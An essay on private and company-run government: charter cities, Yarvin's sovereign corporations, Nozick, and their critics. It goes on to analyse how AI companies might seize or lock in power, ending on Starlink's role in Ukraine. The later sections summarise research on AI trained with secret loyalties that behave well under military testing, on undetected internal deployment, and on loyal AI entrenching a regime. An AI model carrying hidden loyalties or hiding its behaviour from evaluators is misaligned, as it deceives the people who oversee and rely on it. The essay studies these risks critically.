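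His model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that people can move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. Everyone lives on dividends, so jobs do not limit where people live. No town's services help or harm its neighbours. Each town has an ideal size, which depends on something scarce such as the length of its beach, and it tries to attract people when it is below that size and to reduce its population when it is above it. Under these assumptions, people sort themselves into the towns that suit them, even if no town changes its policies to please anyone.

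Tiebout knew that his model simplified real life. A town suffers if the police next door are inadequate, and the more it costs to move, the worse the sorting works. A company that governed a city would have much the same hold over its residents as the online marketplace had over the lamp maker, except that a household pays the cost of moving only once. If moving would cost $20,000 and the household plans to stay another ten years, the company can take up to $2,000 a year from it (ignoring interest) before leaving becomes worthwhile. Newcomers have not yet paid to settle in, so a growing city has to offer them decent terms, but once the city is full, the company will be tempted to take more from residents.

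Not everyone has to be ready to move, however. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a minority of well-informed movers puts pressure on local governments, which benefits everybody. This seems right when a town has to offer all its residents the same deal. A company that could give a private discount to an employer ready to move would satisfy the movers without improving anything for the rest.

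Tiebout's towns were also American municipalities with elections, subject to state and federal courts. Residents could vote, and they kept their constitutional rights if they moved. His paper is therefore a good argument for having many local governments, but a poor guide to what the threat of leaving could do by itself.

The usual names for the two ways of responding to a bad organisation, "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (complaining, voting or protesting), come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). One of his starting points was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about quality switched to lorries, and the railway, which could count on public money, lost the people most likely to complain. The same could happen to a city if its doctors, lawyers and business owners left first.

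Hirschman later wrote that he had considered exit generally effortless and voice typically demanding, and that the American protests of 1970 had reminded him of exceptions. His original assumption works for someone buying soap, but someone with a mortgage, a job and two children at school can write to the council far more easily than they can emigrate.

### Romer's guarantor

The economist Paul Romer wanted people who had never had the option to be able to choose a well-run city. In *Technologies, Rules, and Progress*, Romer (2010) argues that bad rules hold poor countries back more than any lack of technology, and that rules are hard to change because everybody has to change together. A new city on empty land avoids this problem, he argues, because only people who like its rules need to move there. His models were Hong Kong, where many Chinese people chose to live under British administration,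 and Shenzhen, where China's government copied some of Hong Kong's market rules.

*Success and the City* (Fuller and Romer, 2012) sets out what a charter city would need: about 1,000 square kilometres of undeveloped land, a charter stating the broad rules, freedom to enter and leave, and equal treatment of residents under the law. A host country provides the land, a source country provides the people, and a partner or guarantor country makes sure the charter holds for decades. One country can fill all three roles if investors trust it, as China did in Shenzhen.

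In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Charter Cities*, Romer explained the guarantor by comparing the arrangement to a mortgage. A lender will give a stranger a million dollars only because a judge can take the house if the borrower stops paying, so the borrower gains by giving up some control. A poor government that wants a foreign company to build an airport is in the borrower's position. Investors also fear obstruction that stops short of seizure. Singapore built an industrial park near Shanghai that competed with one the local authorities preferred, and Romer had heard that a pile of dirt appeared on the access road and nobody could find out whose job it was to move it.

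In this scheme the outside power is another government, with its own courts and voters. Fuller and Romer also expected charter cities to move to local elections as they grew. Romer's view is therefore very different from that of people who want companies to rule, though writers often group him with them.

Honduras amended its constitution in 2011 to allow charter cities. Its president would appoint the first governor and a nine-member Transparency Commission, which would choose later governors until elections began. Sandefur and Vaishnav (2012), in *Imagine There's No Country*, liked the basic idea but doubted that Honduras would keep its commitment, because the country had gone through six successful coups since 1954 and a future government might revoke the charter. They also expected many residents to be foreigners who could not vote. Honduras was trying to repeat Hong Kong's success "without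 Britain", since Mauritius had agreed in principle to hear appeals from the city's courts but no country had offered to take on the rest of Britain's role.

A guarantor would share the blame for a distant city's police for decades, and Canada evidently wasn't tempted by the reward that Devpolicy's *Why charter cities have failed* (2019) describes, a strong and low-risk return on investment. Romer left the Honduran project in 2012. According to Planetizen, the government's agency had signed a memorandum with a group of investors, and he thought it should have consulted the commission first. The private city of Próspera came later, under a different law. Nobody has built a charter city with a foreign guarantor, so Romer's version of the idea remains untested.

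### Srinivasan's founders and Yarvin's shareholders

In *The Network State* (2022), Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, proposes building a state by starting with people and acquiring land later. A founder would gather an online community around a shared moral aim. The members would learn to act together, build an economy on a cryptocurrency, buy houses and then neighbourhoods in many countries, and publish a verifiable count of their population, income and land. Eventually, an existing state would recognise the network as a state. Srinivasan supports that last step by pointing to very small countries such as Palau, which has 18,000 residents and full sovereignty, according to The Point's *Turbo America*.

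Palau, however, has a territory in which nobody else makes the law. A network with buildings in forty countries would be subject to forty legal systems, and each government could tax or raid the buildings in its own country. Srinivasan's community could still be worth joining, and its members could leave by selling their property and quitting the network. But only states can grant recognition, at their discretion, and until they do, the community is closer to a club that owns property than to a government.

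Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who used to blog as Mencius Moldbug, would do away with the guarantor as well as the voters. In *Against political freedom* (2007), a post on his blog Unqualified Reservations, he defines a state as "a business which owns a country". Shareholders elect a board, the board hires and fires managers, and residents are customers. The state might live on a property tax at a rate fixed by contract, so it would earn more by making the place pleasant and raising land values. Yarvin argues that it would keep its promises because breaking them would sink the share price. Residents may say what they like, but "there is no political freedom because there is no politics". The following year he proposed covering the world with tens or even hundreds of thousands of such companies. He called this design "all 'exit,' no 'voice'" in an essay that Cave Complex reprinted in *Patchwork,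 A Reader*.

Owners who profit from land values have a reason to keep the streets safe, which many dictators lack. But higher land values do not necessarily mean that residents are better off. An owner might raise land values by evicting everyone who is poor or ill, and customers with little money have little influence on a business.

Shareholders in a sovereign company may also have nobody to protect them from its chief executive. An ordinary company's board can dismiss a chief executive because a court will back it and the police will remove anyone who refuses to go, but in a sovereign company the chief executive commands the police. Compact's *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch* makes a related argument from company law, that people acquire shares voluntarily in a market and that nobody could properly incorporate a nation and issue shares in it. Yarvin himself, in a passage that Econlib quotes,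 bases ownership of a country simply on "stable and exclusive military control". On that view, a chief executive who seized the army would become the country's owner.

Yarvin's solution is to lock every government weapon, down to small arms, with a cryptographic code so that rebels' guns would not fire. Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, which quotes the proposal, treats it as clever speculative fiction and accuses Yarvin of later supporting the sort of populist strongman his early essays warned against. The locks would not solve the problem, because whoever controlled the codes would control the country, and shareholders would have no court in which to sue to get the codes back.

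*Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit* (Smith and Burrows, 2021) places Yarvin's company-states in a tradition that goes back at least to the 1990s book *The Sovereign Individual*. Thinkers in this tradition want to leave politics rather than win at it. Romer shares the interest in leaving, but he wanted someone with authority over the city who could enforce its commitments.

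### Nozick's dominant agency

Yarvin accepts conquest as a starting point. The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked whether a private firm could come to monopolise force without violating anybody's rights. He was answering anarchists who thought that no state could do so without violating rights.

Nozick imagines people with no government who nevertheless have rights to life, liberty and property, including a right to punish those who violate them. Enforcing these rights individually is dangerous and leads to feuds, so people pay firms, which he calls protective agencies, to do it for them. Eventually the clients of two agencies quarrel and the agencies disagree about who is right. If they fight and one keeps winning, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each wins near its own base, clients move or change agency until each firm has its own territory.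 If they are evenly matched, they agree to obey a common court to avoid constant fighting. In each case, almost everyone in an area ends up under one system. Unlike most products, protection tends towards this result because a policy with the second-strongest agency isn't much use against a client of the strongest.

A few independents still insist on enforcing their own rights. Nozick argues that the dominant agency may stop them from using unreliable methods to punish its clients, since anyone may guard against a serious risk of undeserved punishment. The agency has the same right as everyone else, but only the agency is strong enough to act on it. It is now what he calls an ultraminimal state, which monopolises force but protects only those who pay.

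The ban leaves the independents less able to defend themselves, and Nozick thinks people who impose such a disadvantage for their own safety owe compensation. The cheapest way to compensate the independents is to protect them against the agency's clients and charge them no more than they would have spent protecting themselves. The agency now has a monopoly and protects everyone in its territory, so it has become a minimal state without anyone planning it.

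The economist Murray Rothbard, an anarchist, objected that no actual state began this way and that compensating people does not entitle anyone to impose a ban on them without their consent. The second objection is more serious, because being willing to pay someone does not normally entitle you to impose a deal they dislike.

Even if Nozick is right and a company reached this position, it would be legitimate by his standard only if it had won its customers and land by free exchange, left alone any rival whose procedures were reliable, and protected the people who refused to sign up. It also could not tax anyone to pay for anything beyond protection. The company must really have done these things, because Nozick holds that a title to property depends on its actual history, and it would be odd to ask less of a title to rule. A technology company that grew on patents, public contracts and radio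 licences would have difficulty showing such a history, since all of them depend on a state's coercion.

Even a private government that came to power without wronging anyone may lack the right to rule. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues that a state can be justified by showing that it does good and could have arisen innocently, but that it has a right to rule particular people only if they consent. For example, a security firm that protects a street very well has earned its fee from its customers, but neighbours who never hired it don't owe it obedience.

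### Variety as insurance

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill worries that one set of values could spread across the world and then become permanent, along with its mistakes. He suggests that charter cities could help preserve different kinds of society, so that people could compare them and learn. Supporters of charter cities tend to favour free markets, but he thinks one could also be Marxist or environmentalist.

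This argument supports having many cities more than it supports having private ones, and it works only if the cities are independent of each other. A hundred cities that shared an investor, a cloud supplier and a security contractor could all go wrong at once. MacAskill also recognises that, paradoxically, a world that stays open to change may have to make a few rules permanent, such as the freedom to move. Somebody would have to enforce those rules on cities that wanted to stop their residents from leaving.

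### Three objections

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) is mainly about employers. By private government she means authority that can give people orders and punish them while treating its decisions as none of their business. She argues that many American workers live under it, and that some employers punish them for what they say or do outside work. She answers the claim that workers can always quit by pointing out that Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. In a reply published with the book, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that firms compete for staff and have reputations to protect, so most of them behave much better than the law requires.

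Cowen's reply has some force where jobs are plentiful, but less in a company town such as Starbase, where a quarrel with one organisation can put both a person's job and home at risk. Anderson wants workers to have enforceable rights and some say in how the firm is run, though she doesn't conclude that firms should have no bosses. A private city could offer similar rights and a say in how it is run, but it would then be less like the one Yarvin proposes.

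Chiara Cordelli's objection in *The Privatized State* (2020) would apply even to a well-run company. Cordelli, a political philosopher who draws on Kant, argues that people bound by a decision about who gets welfare or goes to prison should be able to see it as made in the name of all of them, through institutions they share. A private body acts on its own judgement, so it subjects people to somebody else's will, however kind or efficient it is. A government contract does not fix this, because no contract can spell out every decision in advance.

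An advocate of charter cities can answer that residents agreed to the company's judgement when they moved in. That is fair for the adults who moved, but their children never agreed, and after thirty years those children may be most of the city. Cordelli has more difficulty with governments that rule in everyone's name but do it terribly. By 2010 Honduras had 82 murders a year for every 100,000 people, according to Sandefur and Vaishnav, and a parent there might reasonably prefer a competent company to a legitimate police force that doesn't come. Cordelli could accept that the parent should move to the company's city and still deny that the company has a right to rule.

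The historian Quinn Slobodian argues in *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023) that admirers of special zones want capitalism without democracy. In his account, they have given up on persuading voters, so they create places where voters have no power over property. In an extract published by Fortune, he calls the planned Honduran zones "veritable colonies within the nation", where foreigners would staff the courts, train the police and run the prisons.

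Yarvin would hardly dispute the charge about democracy. Romer would, because he eventually wanted elections. But Sandefur and Vaishnav, who were much friendlier to Romer than Slobodian is, also thought one purpose of the Honduran law was to put market-oriented policies "outside the reach of future elected leaders". Supporters see the zones as a remedy for bad government. Frazier (2018), in *Emergence of a New Hanseatic League*, expects them to bring transparent and accountable government to billions of people as trust in public institutions falls. The thousands of existing zones do not settle the argument, because most are industrial parks with tax breaks and hardly anyone lives in them.

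### What leaving requires

Exit can replace elections only if people can take their wealth with them. Adam Smith noted in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that owners can move capital away from a burdensome tax but cannot move land. A house cannot be moved either. When a city's owner doubles its fees, buyers offer less for every house there, so a family that sells and leaves still bears much of the loss. Srinivasan's cryptocurrency would help people whose savings are in cash or shares, but most families have more to lose in a home, a job and friends nearby.

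Residents who want to leave also need somewhere to go. Fuller and Romer cite a Gallup estimate that 630 million people would like to move permanently to another country, and they propose charter cities because rich countries won't admit so many. So a migrant who came to dislike the only charter city in the region might have no alternative except the place he or she had fled. Competition would begin to protect such people only once several cities were willing to take them. In a space settlement, even a rich resident might need the operator's permission to board the only ship home.

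Finally, someone other than the ruler has to protect residents' ability to leave. A government that is losing people can improve its services, and Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, thought that small modern states could keep their citizens this way. But a government can also stop people from leaving, as East Germany did by building a wall. A company might manage with less, for example by holding back deposits, calling in debts or refusing to release medical and school records, and a resident would need a court that the company did not control to stop it. Romer's guarantor could provide one. In Yarvin's system the only protection is the company's reputation, which works if future customers hear about the mistreatment and care about the people who suffered it. If they don't, only the guards could let a resident out, and Yarvin's weapons locks would disable the gun of any guard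 who sided with the resident.

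## The view that AI companies could seize or lock in power

Yarvin wanted locks on his company's guns because he could not rely on the people carrying them. All rulers have this problem. They need soldiers to put down revolts, officials to run the country and workers to produce wealth they can tax, and any of these people can refuse, stall or change sides. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, a KGB special-forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

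The most pessimistic view of technology companies is that AI could remove the check on power that comes from needing human supporters. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that even dictators depend on supporters who can abandon or overthrow them. A dictator whose army consisted of drones and robots trained to follow orders would not face that risk. This argument applies to AI companies because whoever trains the machines is the first to decide whose orders they follow.

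*Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, extends the argument to civilian work. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, so anyone with a very large plan has had to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project fits this argument poorly, because most of its workers did not know they were building a bomb. The people who can act as a check are those who know enough to object and whose refusal would stop the work. There may never have been many of them, and AI could reduce their number to almost zero.

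How much human work AI would have to take over depends on the route to power. A coup might require automating only soldiers and some administrators, while making a whole population economically unnecessary would require automating far more. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that forecasts of whether AI will fully replace workers diverge sharply because they depend on how fast AI improves, how quickly firms adopt it and how well it can substitute for people.

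*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, sets three conditions for the worst outcome. AI must let a small group acquire power, the group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that only gets very rich does not meet these conditions. Stead and Hobbs also observe that company leaders have had to rely on boards and senior executives, much as heads of state rely on generals. If AI can replace those colleagues too, companies could lose this check on their leaders before other institutions do.

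### A growing lead that outsiders cannot see

AI companies use AI to do AI research. If better AI speeds up that research, and faster research produces better AI, progress could become self-reinforcing, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work. AI's growth has little effect on the total while its contribution is small, but once that contribution rivals the human one, total research effort starts to grow at roughly AI's rate.

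This matters for power because it changes what a head start is worth. Suppose two companies follow the same path and one is a year ahead. If both grow at a constant rate, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio for ever. If growth itself speeds up, the ratio widens. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example, which they apply to whole economies, in which size at time t is

E(t) = e^(tⁿ)

With n = 1, growth is exponential, and a lead of one unit of time always makes the leader about 2.7 times as large. With n = 2, the growth rate itself rises over time, and the same lead makes the leader about 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. The follower falls further behind without making any mistake, because the leader is always further along the same curve and so growing at a faster rate.

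The example assumes that the follower has to make every advance on its own. Real followers can copy published methods, hire the leader's staff and train their models on the leader's outputs. The explosion might also end quickly, which 80,000 Hours acknowledges would let laggards catch up.

Outsiders may not know how large the lead is. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, because AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable staff and automating AI research brings the biggest advantage. In 2024 Google was using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code, and by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies.

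A company in this position has a reason to limit sales of its best AI, since its customers include competitors. Stix and colleagues think some systems may be used only inside the company that made them, possibly with fewer safeguards than publicly released systems. A few employees would then have tools that no regulator, journalist or rival had tried.

Stix and colleagues worry that a company could use AI in place of human staff to build up power undetected until it was large enough to disrupt democratic institutions. Hiring 100,000 researchers would attract attention, but running 100,000 copies of a model would need only data centres. An inspector who measured the data centres' electricity use would not learn whether the machines were answering customers' questions or designing weapons. Stix and colleagues admit that very little is publicly known about how companies use AI internally, so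 the argument is hard to test.

### Deliberate seizure

The leaders of a company ahead in AI would still have to turn its technical lead into control over other people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) describes three ways a small group might use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to him or her alone. The leaders of an AI company could secretly make its AI loyal to themselves. Or a few people in a company or a government could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could use it to gain power until a coup became possible.

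Openly loyal AI would mostly help presidents, and the merger of state and technology companies that Bremmer fears could lead to it. Secret loyalty suits a company best. The plotters would first train a model to behave normally almost all the time but to serve them in certain circumstances. The company would then use that model to help build the next one, and the model would pass on the loyalty through the training data it generated or the code it wrote. By the time an army bought a descendant of the original model, people outside the plot might have no reason to suspect it. The army's tests would find nothing, because the system would behave well during them and the army's tools for inspecting it would be less advanced. During the coup, the system would follow the company's leaders.

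Coup plotters might not need to control the whole army. According to 80,000 Hours, several coups in history have succeeded with only a few battalions, which persuaded other forces not to intervene. AI that ran only the army's communications or logistics could also prevent intervention, by keeping units loyal to the government in their barracks for a day.

A plot to train hidden loyalties into AI systems is most fragile at the start. Many engineers now see how a company trains its models, so a plotter would have to hide the extra training from them or win them over. Internal automation matters so much to the argument because fewer people could notice the extra training if AI did most of the training and checking. An army that bought its AI from several suppliers would also be harder to capture, because each hidden loyalty would reach only some of its systems.

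A company with a large enough lead in hacking could take over military AI that somebody else had built. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a successful hack, unlike a bombing, lets the attacker use an enemy's weapons instead of only destroying them.

They also suggest that a company at the technological frontier could quickly build an army from scratch if robots built the factories. To show how little space such an army might need, they calculate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. However, they use a volume of 16 cubic centimetres for a box measuring 4 × 4 × 2 centimetres, which actually holds 32, so ten billion drones would slightly overflow the hangar they have in mind. Storing the drones would still be easier than making ten billion working ones without a government noticing the orders for batteries and explosives.

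The AI itself would also pose a great risk to a plotter. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argued that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and cannot easily have people control it at the same time. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup would be its best opportunity to pursue them. This risk might deter a cautious executive, but perhaps not one who feared that a rival was about to attempt the same thing.

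A successful coup would give the plotters only one country. Other governments would still have armies, and some would have AI. 80,000 Hours therefore treats a coup as one step towards extreme concentration of power, which might still be a long way off.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A company might instead become so rich that it would not need to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion" in which AI designs robots, the robots build factories and the factories make more robots. Human labour would no longer limit production, so output could grow as fast as robots could make more robots.

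A calculation shows what this would take. The figures are an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose a company produces $50 billion of output a year, while the rest of the world produces $115 trillion and grows by 3 per cent a year. The world's output is then 2,300 times the company's. If the company's output multiplies by g each year, it catches up after

years to parity = ln(2,300) ÷ ln(g ÷ 1.03)

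| The company's output | Years until it matches everyone else's |
|---|---|
| doubles every 2.5 years | 31 |
| doubles every year | 11.7 |
| triples every year | 7.2 |
| doubles every six months | 5.7 |

The slowest and fastest rates come from rough estimates by MacAskill and Moorhouse. If an automated factory could build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of such factories were building more factories, their number would double about every 2.5 years. Robots could multiply faster. A robot that cost $100,000, did $250,000 worth of work a year and cost $25,000 a year to run would pay for itself in less than six months, and its owner could then buy another.

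The company's starting size matters far less than its growth rate and how long it can sustain that rate. A company that started ten times as large and doubled every year would reach parity only three and a half years sooner. With yearly doubling, output has to grow more than 3,000-fold without a serious interruption. Construction, permits and chip supply might prevent this. Shortages of energy or minerals would not obviously do so, since total world output at parity would still be less than three times today's.

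The calculation also assumes that the rest of the world keeps growing at 3 per cent a year. If the company sold its AI, its customers would grow faster too. If the rest of the world grew by 30 per cent a year, the company would need 18 years to reach parity, and if the rest of the world also doubled every year, the company would never reach it. To outgrow everyone, the company would have to keep its best technology to itself or charge so much for it that customers gained almost nothing.

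The company would also run out of customers. At parity it would produce about $162 trillion a year, as much as the rest of the world combined. People could not buy all that unless the company bought a similar amount from them. Most of its production would therefore have to be for its own use, as more factories, robots and data centres, and by then it would resemble a separate country more than a business.

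Finally, governments would have to let it happen. 80,000 Hours notes that no company today earns as much as 1 per cent of world GDP. A company that doubled every year would pass 1 per cent nearly seven years before parity, giving legislatures ample time to tax it or break it up. But a leading company might not need to reach parity. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest it could use a temporary advantage to buy up scarce minerals and the best sites for power stations, file patents on an unprecedented scale, shape regulation, or claim resources on the high seas and in space.

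### Carvalho's black hole

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) offers an explanation of why governments might not intervene. His model is a chain of economic arguments without equations, and he presents the scenario as a "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome.

In Carvalho's account, governments that are short of money and afraid of falling behind China want growth badly enough to exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy and data. They also help finance the companies and protect their secrets, which lowers the companies' borrowing costs. With cheap capital and light regulation, the companies can outbid others for energy suppliers, chip makers and firms that use AI. Businesses do better inside this favoured sector than outside it, so more of the economy moves in, creating what Carvalho calls an "AI black hole".

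Firms that stay outside would end up like the lamp maker that came to rely on an online marketplace, which economists call the hold-up problem. Once an accounting firm had replaced its staff with AI, for example, the supplier could charge almost as much as the staff used to cost. Competition between suppliers would prevent this, so the argument holds only if suppliers are few and willing to act together. Carvalho thinks governments might create that situation by favoring particular companies and relaxing competition law.

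The same dependence would give AI companies leverage over whole countries. If AI did much of a country's work, a company could cause something like a national strike by cutting off access, without having to persuade any workers to take part. It could also keep the service running but make it slightly worse for people it disliked, who would struggle to prove it.

Carvalho finished his essay shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, and he considers what would happen if advanced AI turned out to be inexpensive to build and run. Small organisations and poor countries could then have their own, so threats to cut them off would be much less effective. He thinks the danger of concentration would shrink but not disappear, because the profits might go to large platforms that sold AI applications.

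The part of Carvalho's argument that still holds if AI is cheap concerns relations between rich and poor. Elites have had to put up with workers, and often to educate them and keep them healthy, because they needed them to produce things. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. At present it sells cars, pays wages and taxes, and uses the profit to buy food and hire gardeners. With good enough AI, it could convert the factory to make robots, which could grow the food and tend the garden. The family would no longer need employees or customers, and the state would have no transactions to tax because the family would buy and sell nothing.

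### Losing power without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if AI improved only gradually and nobody tried to take control from them.

In their account, people keep economies and governments on their side in two ways. One is deliberate action through voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other, which is easy to overlook, is that companies and governments need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so even a selfish business wants capable workers and customers with money. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise treats workers' power to withhold their labour as tempering the concentration of wealth and authority.

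The loss of this second kind of influence would start with ordinary business decisions. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments decides faster than one that waits for a manager's approval, and takes customers from it, so other firms hand these decisions to AI too. Young people then stop training for jobs that may not exist in ten years. Human workers become scarcer and less skilled, which makes AI an even better choice. Carvalho describes the same loop in programming. A student who learns that AI now beats 85 per cent of human programmers, up from half, is less likely to study programming. If enough students decide the same way, AI might beat 95 per cent of the next generation without having improved.

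Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits would also have little incentive to represent its citizens. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse, in which governments funded by oil or minerals can neglect their people. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Most of today's rich democracies would likewise have been democracies before they came to depend on AI revenue, which is one of the better reasons to hope they would stay democratic.

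Citizens could still vote to stop the process, but they might not want to. In *Artificial intelligence, the collapse of consumer society, and oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2024) models a society in which the middle class can favor automation even with minimal redistribution. Companies that profit from AI would also have more and more money to spend persuading voters and legislators, so citizens who lost economic influence would find it harder to keep their political influence.

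Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people live well on dividends or public payments but have less and less influence over the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the world is very rich by economic measures.

The companies that made the AI may not gain power from gradual disempowerment. Executives who approve decisions they no longer have time to understand also lose power, and Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could pass to the AI systems themselves. This makes gradual disempowerment a different danger from a coup. Searching AI systems for hidden loyalties might stop a coup, but it wouldn't stop many separate firms from removing people from decisions, each for sensible reasons.

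Seizure and drift can still reinforce each other, as they do in a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours. An American company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The government, worried about China, merges the country's AI projects under a council, on which Apex gets three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies are generating most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, but drops the proposal after the council's economic models predict collapse. Those models run on Apex's systems and subtly favour Apex. By 2035 Apex's executives could take control outright, but they no longer need to, because the government has drifted into dependence on systems with a hidden loyalty to the company.

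### Why such power might last

Dictatorships have always ended eventually. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) examines what ended such regimes and whether the same things would end one run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Past regimes fell because foreign armies invaded, leaders died and their successors had different aims, new technologies changed what people believed, or the regime's own supporters turned on it.

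To last, a regime would first have to keep its goals intact. Written constitutions can survive for centuries, but the people who wrote them are no longer there to explain how they apply to new situations. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a regime could store a whole AI mind that had learned its founders' wishes in detail, and consult it whenever a new question arose. Computers can preserve such a record almost perfectly by keeping several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy had an independent 1 per cent chance of error at a given point in the record, the majority of three copies would be wrong there about once in 3,400 times, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping the copies in different places would also protect the record from any disaster that was not worldwide.

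The AI would then have to keep its original goals. This is less certain, because an AI that learns from experience might change its values, as people do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest asking a fresh copy of the original AI what it would do when an important decision comes up, and telling it only what it needs to know. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that a regime could similarly save one perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workforce with new copies of that model.

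Voting among copies works less well here than for stored data. Copies of one mind are likely to share its blind spots, so they could all agree and still be wrong. A regime that worried about this could forbid whatever might lead its AI to reconsider, including philosophy and new technology. It would stagnate, but it might survive if it had no rivals.

A regime trying to lock in its power would also need to defend itself. AI police and soldiers would not defect if they shared the regime's goals. A regime with overwhelming economic power could build enough of them to watch everyone else, and it would only have to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, founding a serious competitor or leaving its territory to settle elsewhere in space. A leader's death would matter less, because the AI that carried out the leader's wishes would not age. This advantage may be small, since Finnveden,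 Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that dictators would last only about four years longer on average if they did not age. The lock-in argument therefore depends mostly on loyal machines and the absence of rivals.

The paper's conclusion is mostly about what would be feasible, rather than what is likely. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. A single company would first have to gain comparable power by one of the routes above. It would also need a reliable way to give AI the goals it wanted, and according to the paper, nobody has one yet. Without one, a company that seized power might lock in goals it didn't intend.

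However, a regime could become extremely long-lasting even if nobody set out to rule for a million years. AI could speed up technological and political change so much that leaders who only wanted to stay safe for the rest of their lives would need to make their institutions far more stable than any today. Once they had the surveillance, the loyal machines and the backup copies, staying in power for another few centuries might take few extra resources.

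## Who decides when an army depends on a company's satellites

Ukraine's army has already lost satellite links during operations because somebody decided to restrict them. A supplier that could paralyse a country by switching off its AI is still hypothetical.

Starlink's low-orbit satellites connect to small dishes on the ground, called terminals. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, can choose which areas to cover, which terminals can connect and how fast a terminal may move before it loses its connection. An army can buy terminals from almost anyone, but it needs SpaceX's cooperation for as long as it uses them.

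### Crimea and Kherson

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals on 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began. Musk replied the same day that the service was on, and the first terminals arrived two days later. SpaceX donated many of the early ones, and the American aid agency USAID, Poland and others paid for many more. By 2025 Ukraine had about 50,000. Soldiers used them to watch live drone video and direct artillery.

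In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Ukrainian officials asked Musk for coverage there and he refused. Walter Isaacson first wrote, in his 2023 biography of Musk, that Musk had told engineers to switch the service off. Isaacson then corrected himself, because the service had never been on near Crimea. In Isaacson's account, the boats lost their connection and washed ashore.

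Musk himself confirmed that SpaceX refused a request to turn on its satellite service in Crimea. He said that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war, and that American sanctions on Crimea meant it needed Washington's approval. He also said that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to turn the service on, but that he never received one.

What happened in Kherson is less clear. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the command, that Musk had told a senior engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was advancing. At least a hundred terminals lost service. Troops lost sight of Russian forces, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround the Russians at Beryslav stalled, although Ukraine retook the town within weeks. SpaceX called the report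 inaccurate.

There is little doubt that the outages happened, because soldiers described them to the *Financial Times* at the time, but their cause is less certain. SpaceX did not provide coverage in most Russian-held territory, so troops who advanced quickly could have moved beyond the coverage area without anyone ordering a shutdown. Reuters' three sources make a deliberate order more likely than not, but they were anonymous and spoke nearly three years later.

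Neither account includes a request from Washington for the restriction. The Biden administration seems to have left a private citizen to decide how far Ukraine's counter-offensive could rely on its main communications network.

### Washington starts paying

SpaceX asked the Pentagon in September 2022 to take over the cost of Ukraine's Starlink service, and the Pentagon signed a contract the following June. Ukraine later got access to Starshield as well. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises President Zelensky on defence technology, described Starshield to the Associated Press as a package that the Pentagon and the US government manage and offer to partner countries. It has its own fees and terms and a more stable connection. Starshield runs on the same constellation as the civilian service, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine*.

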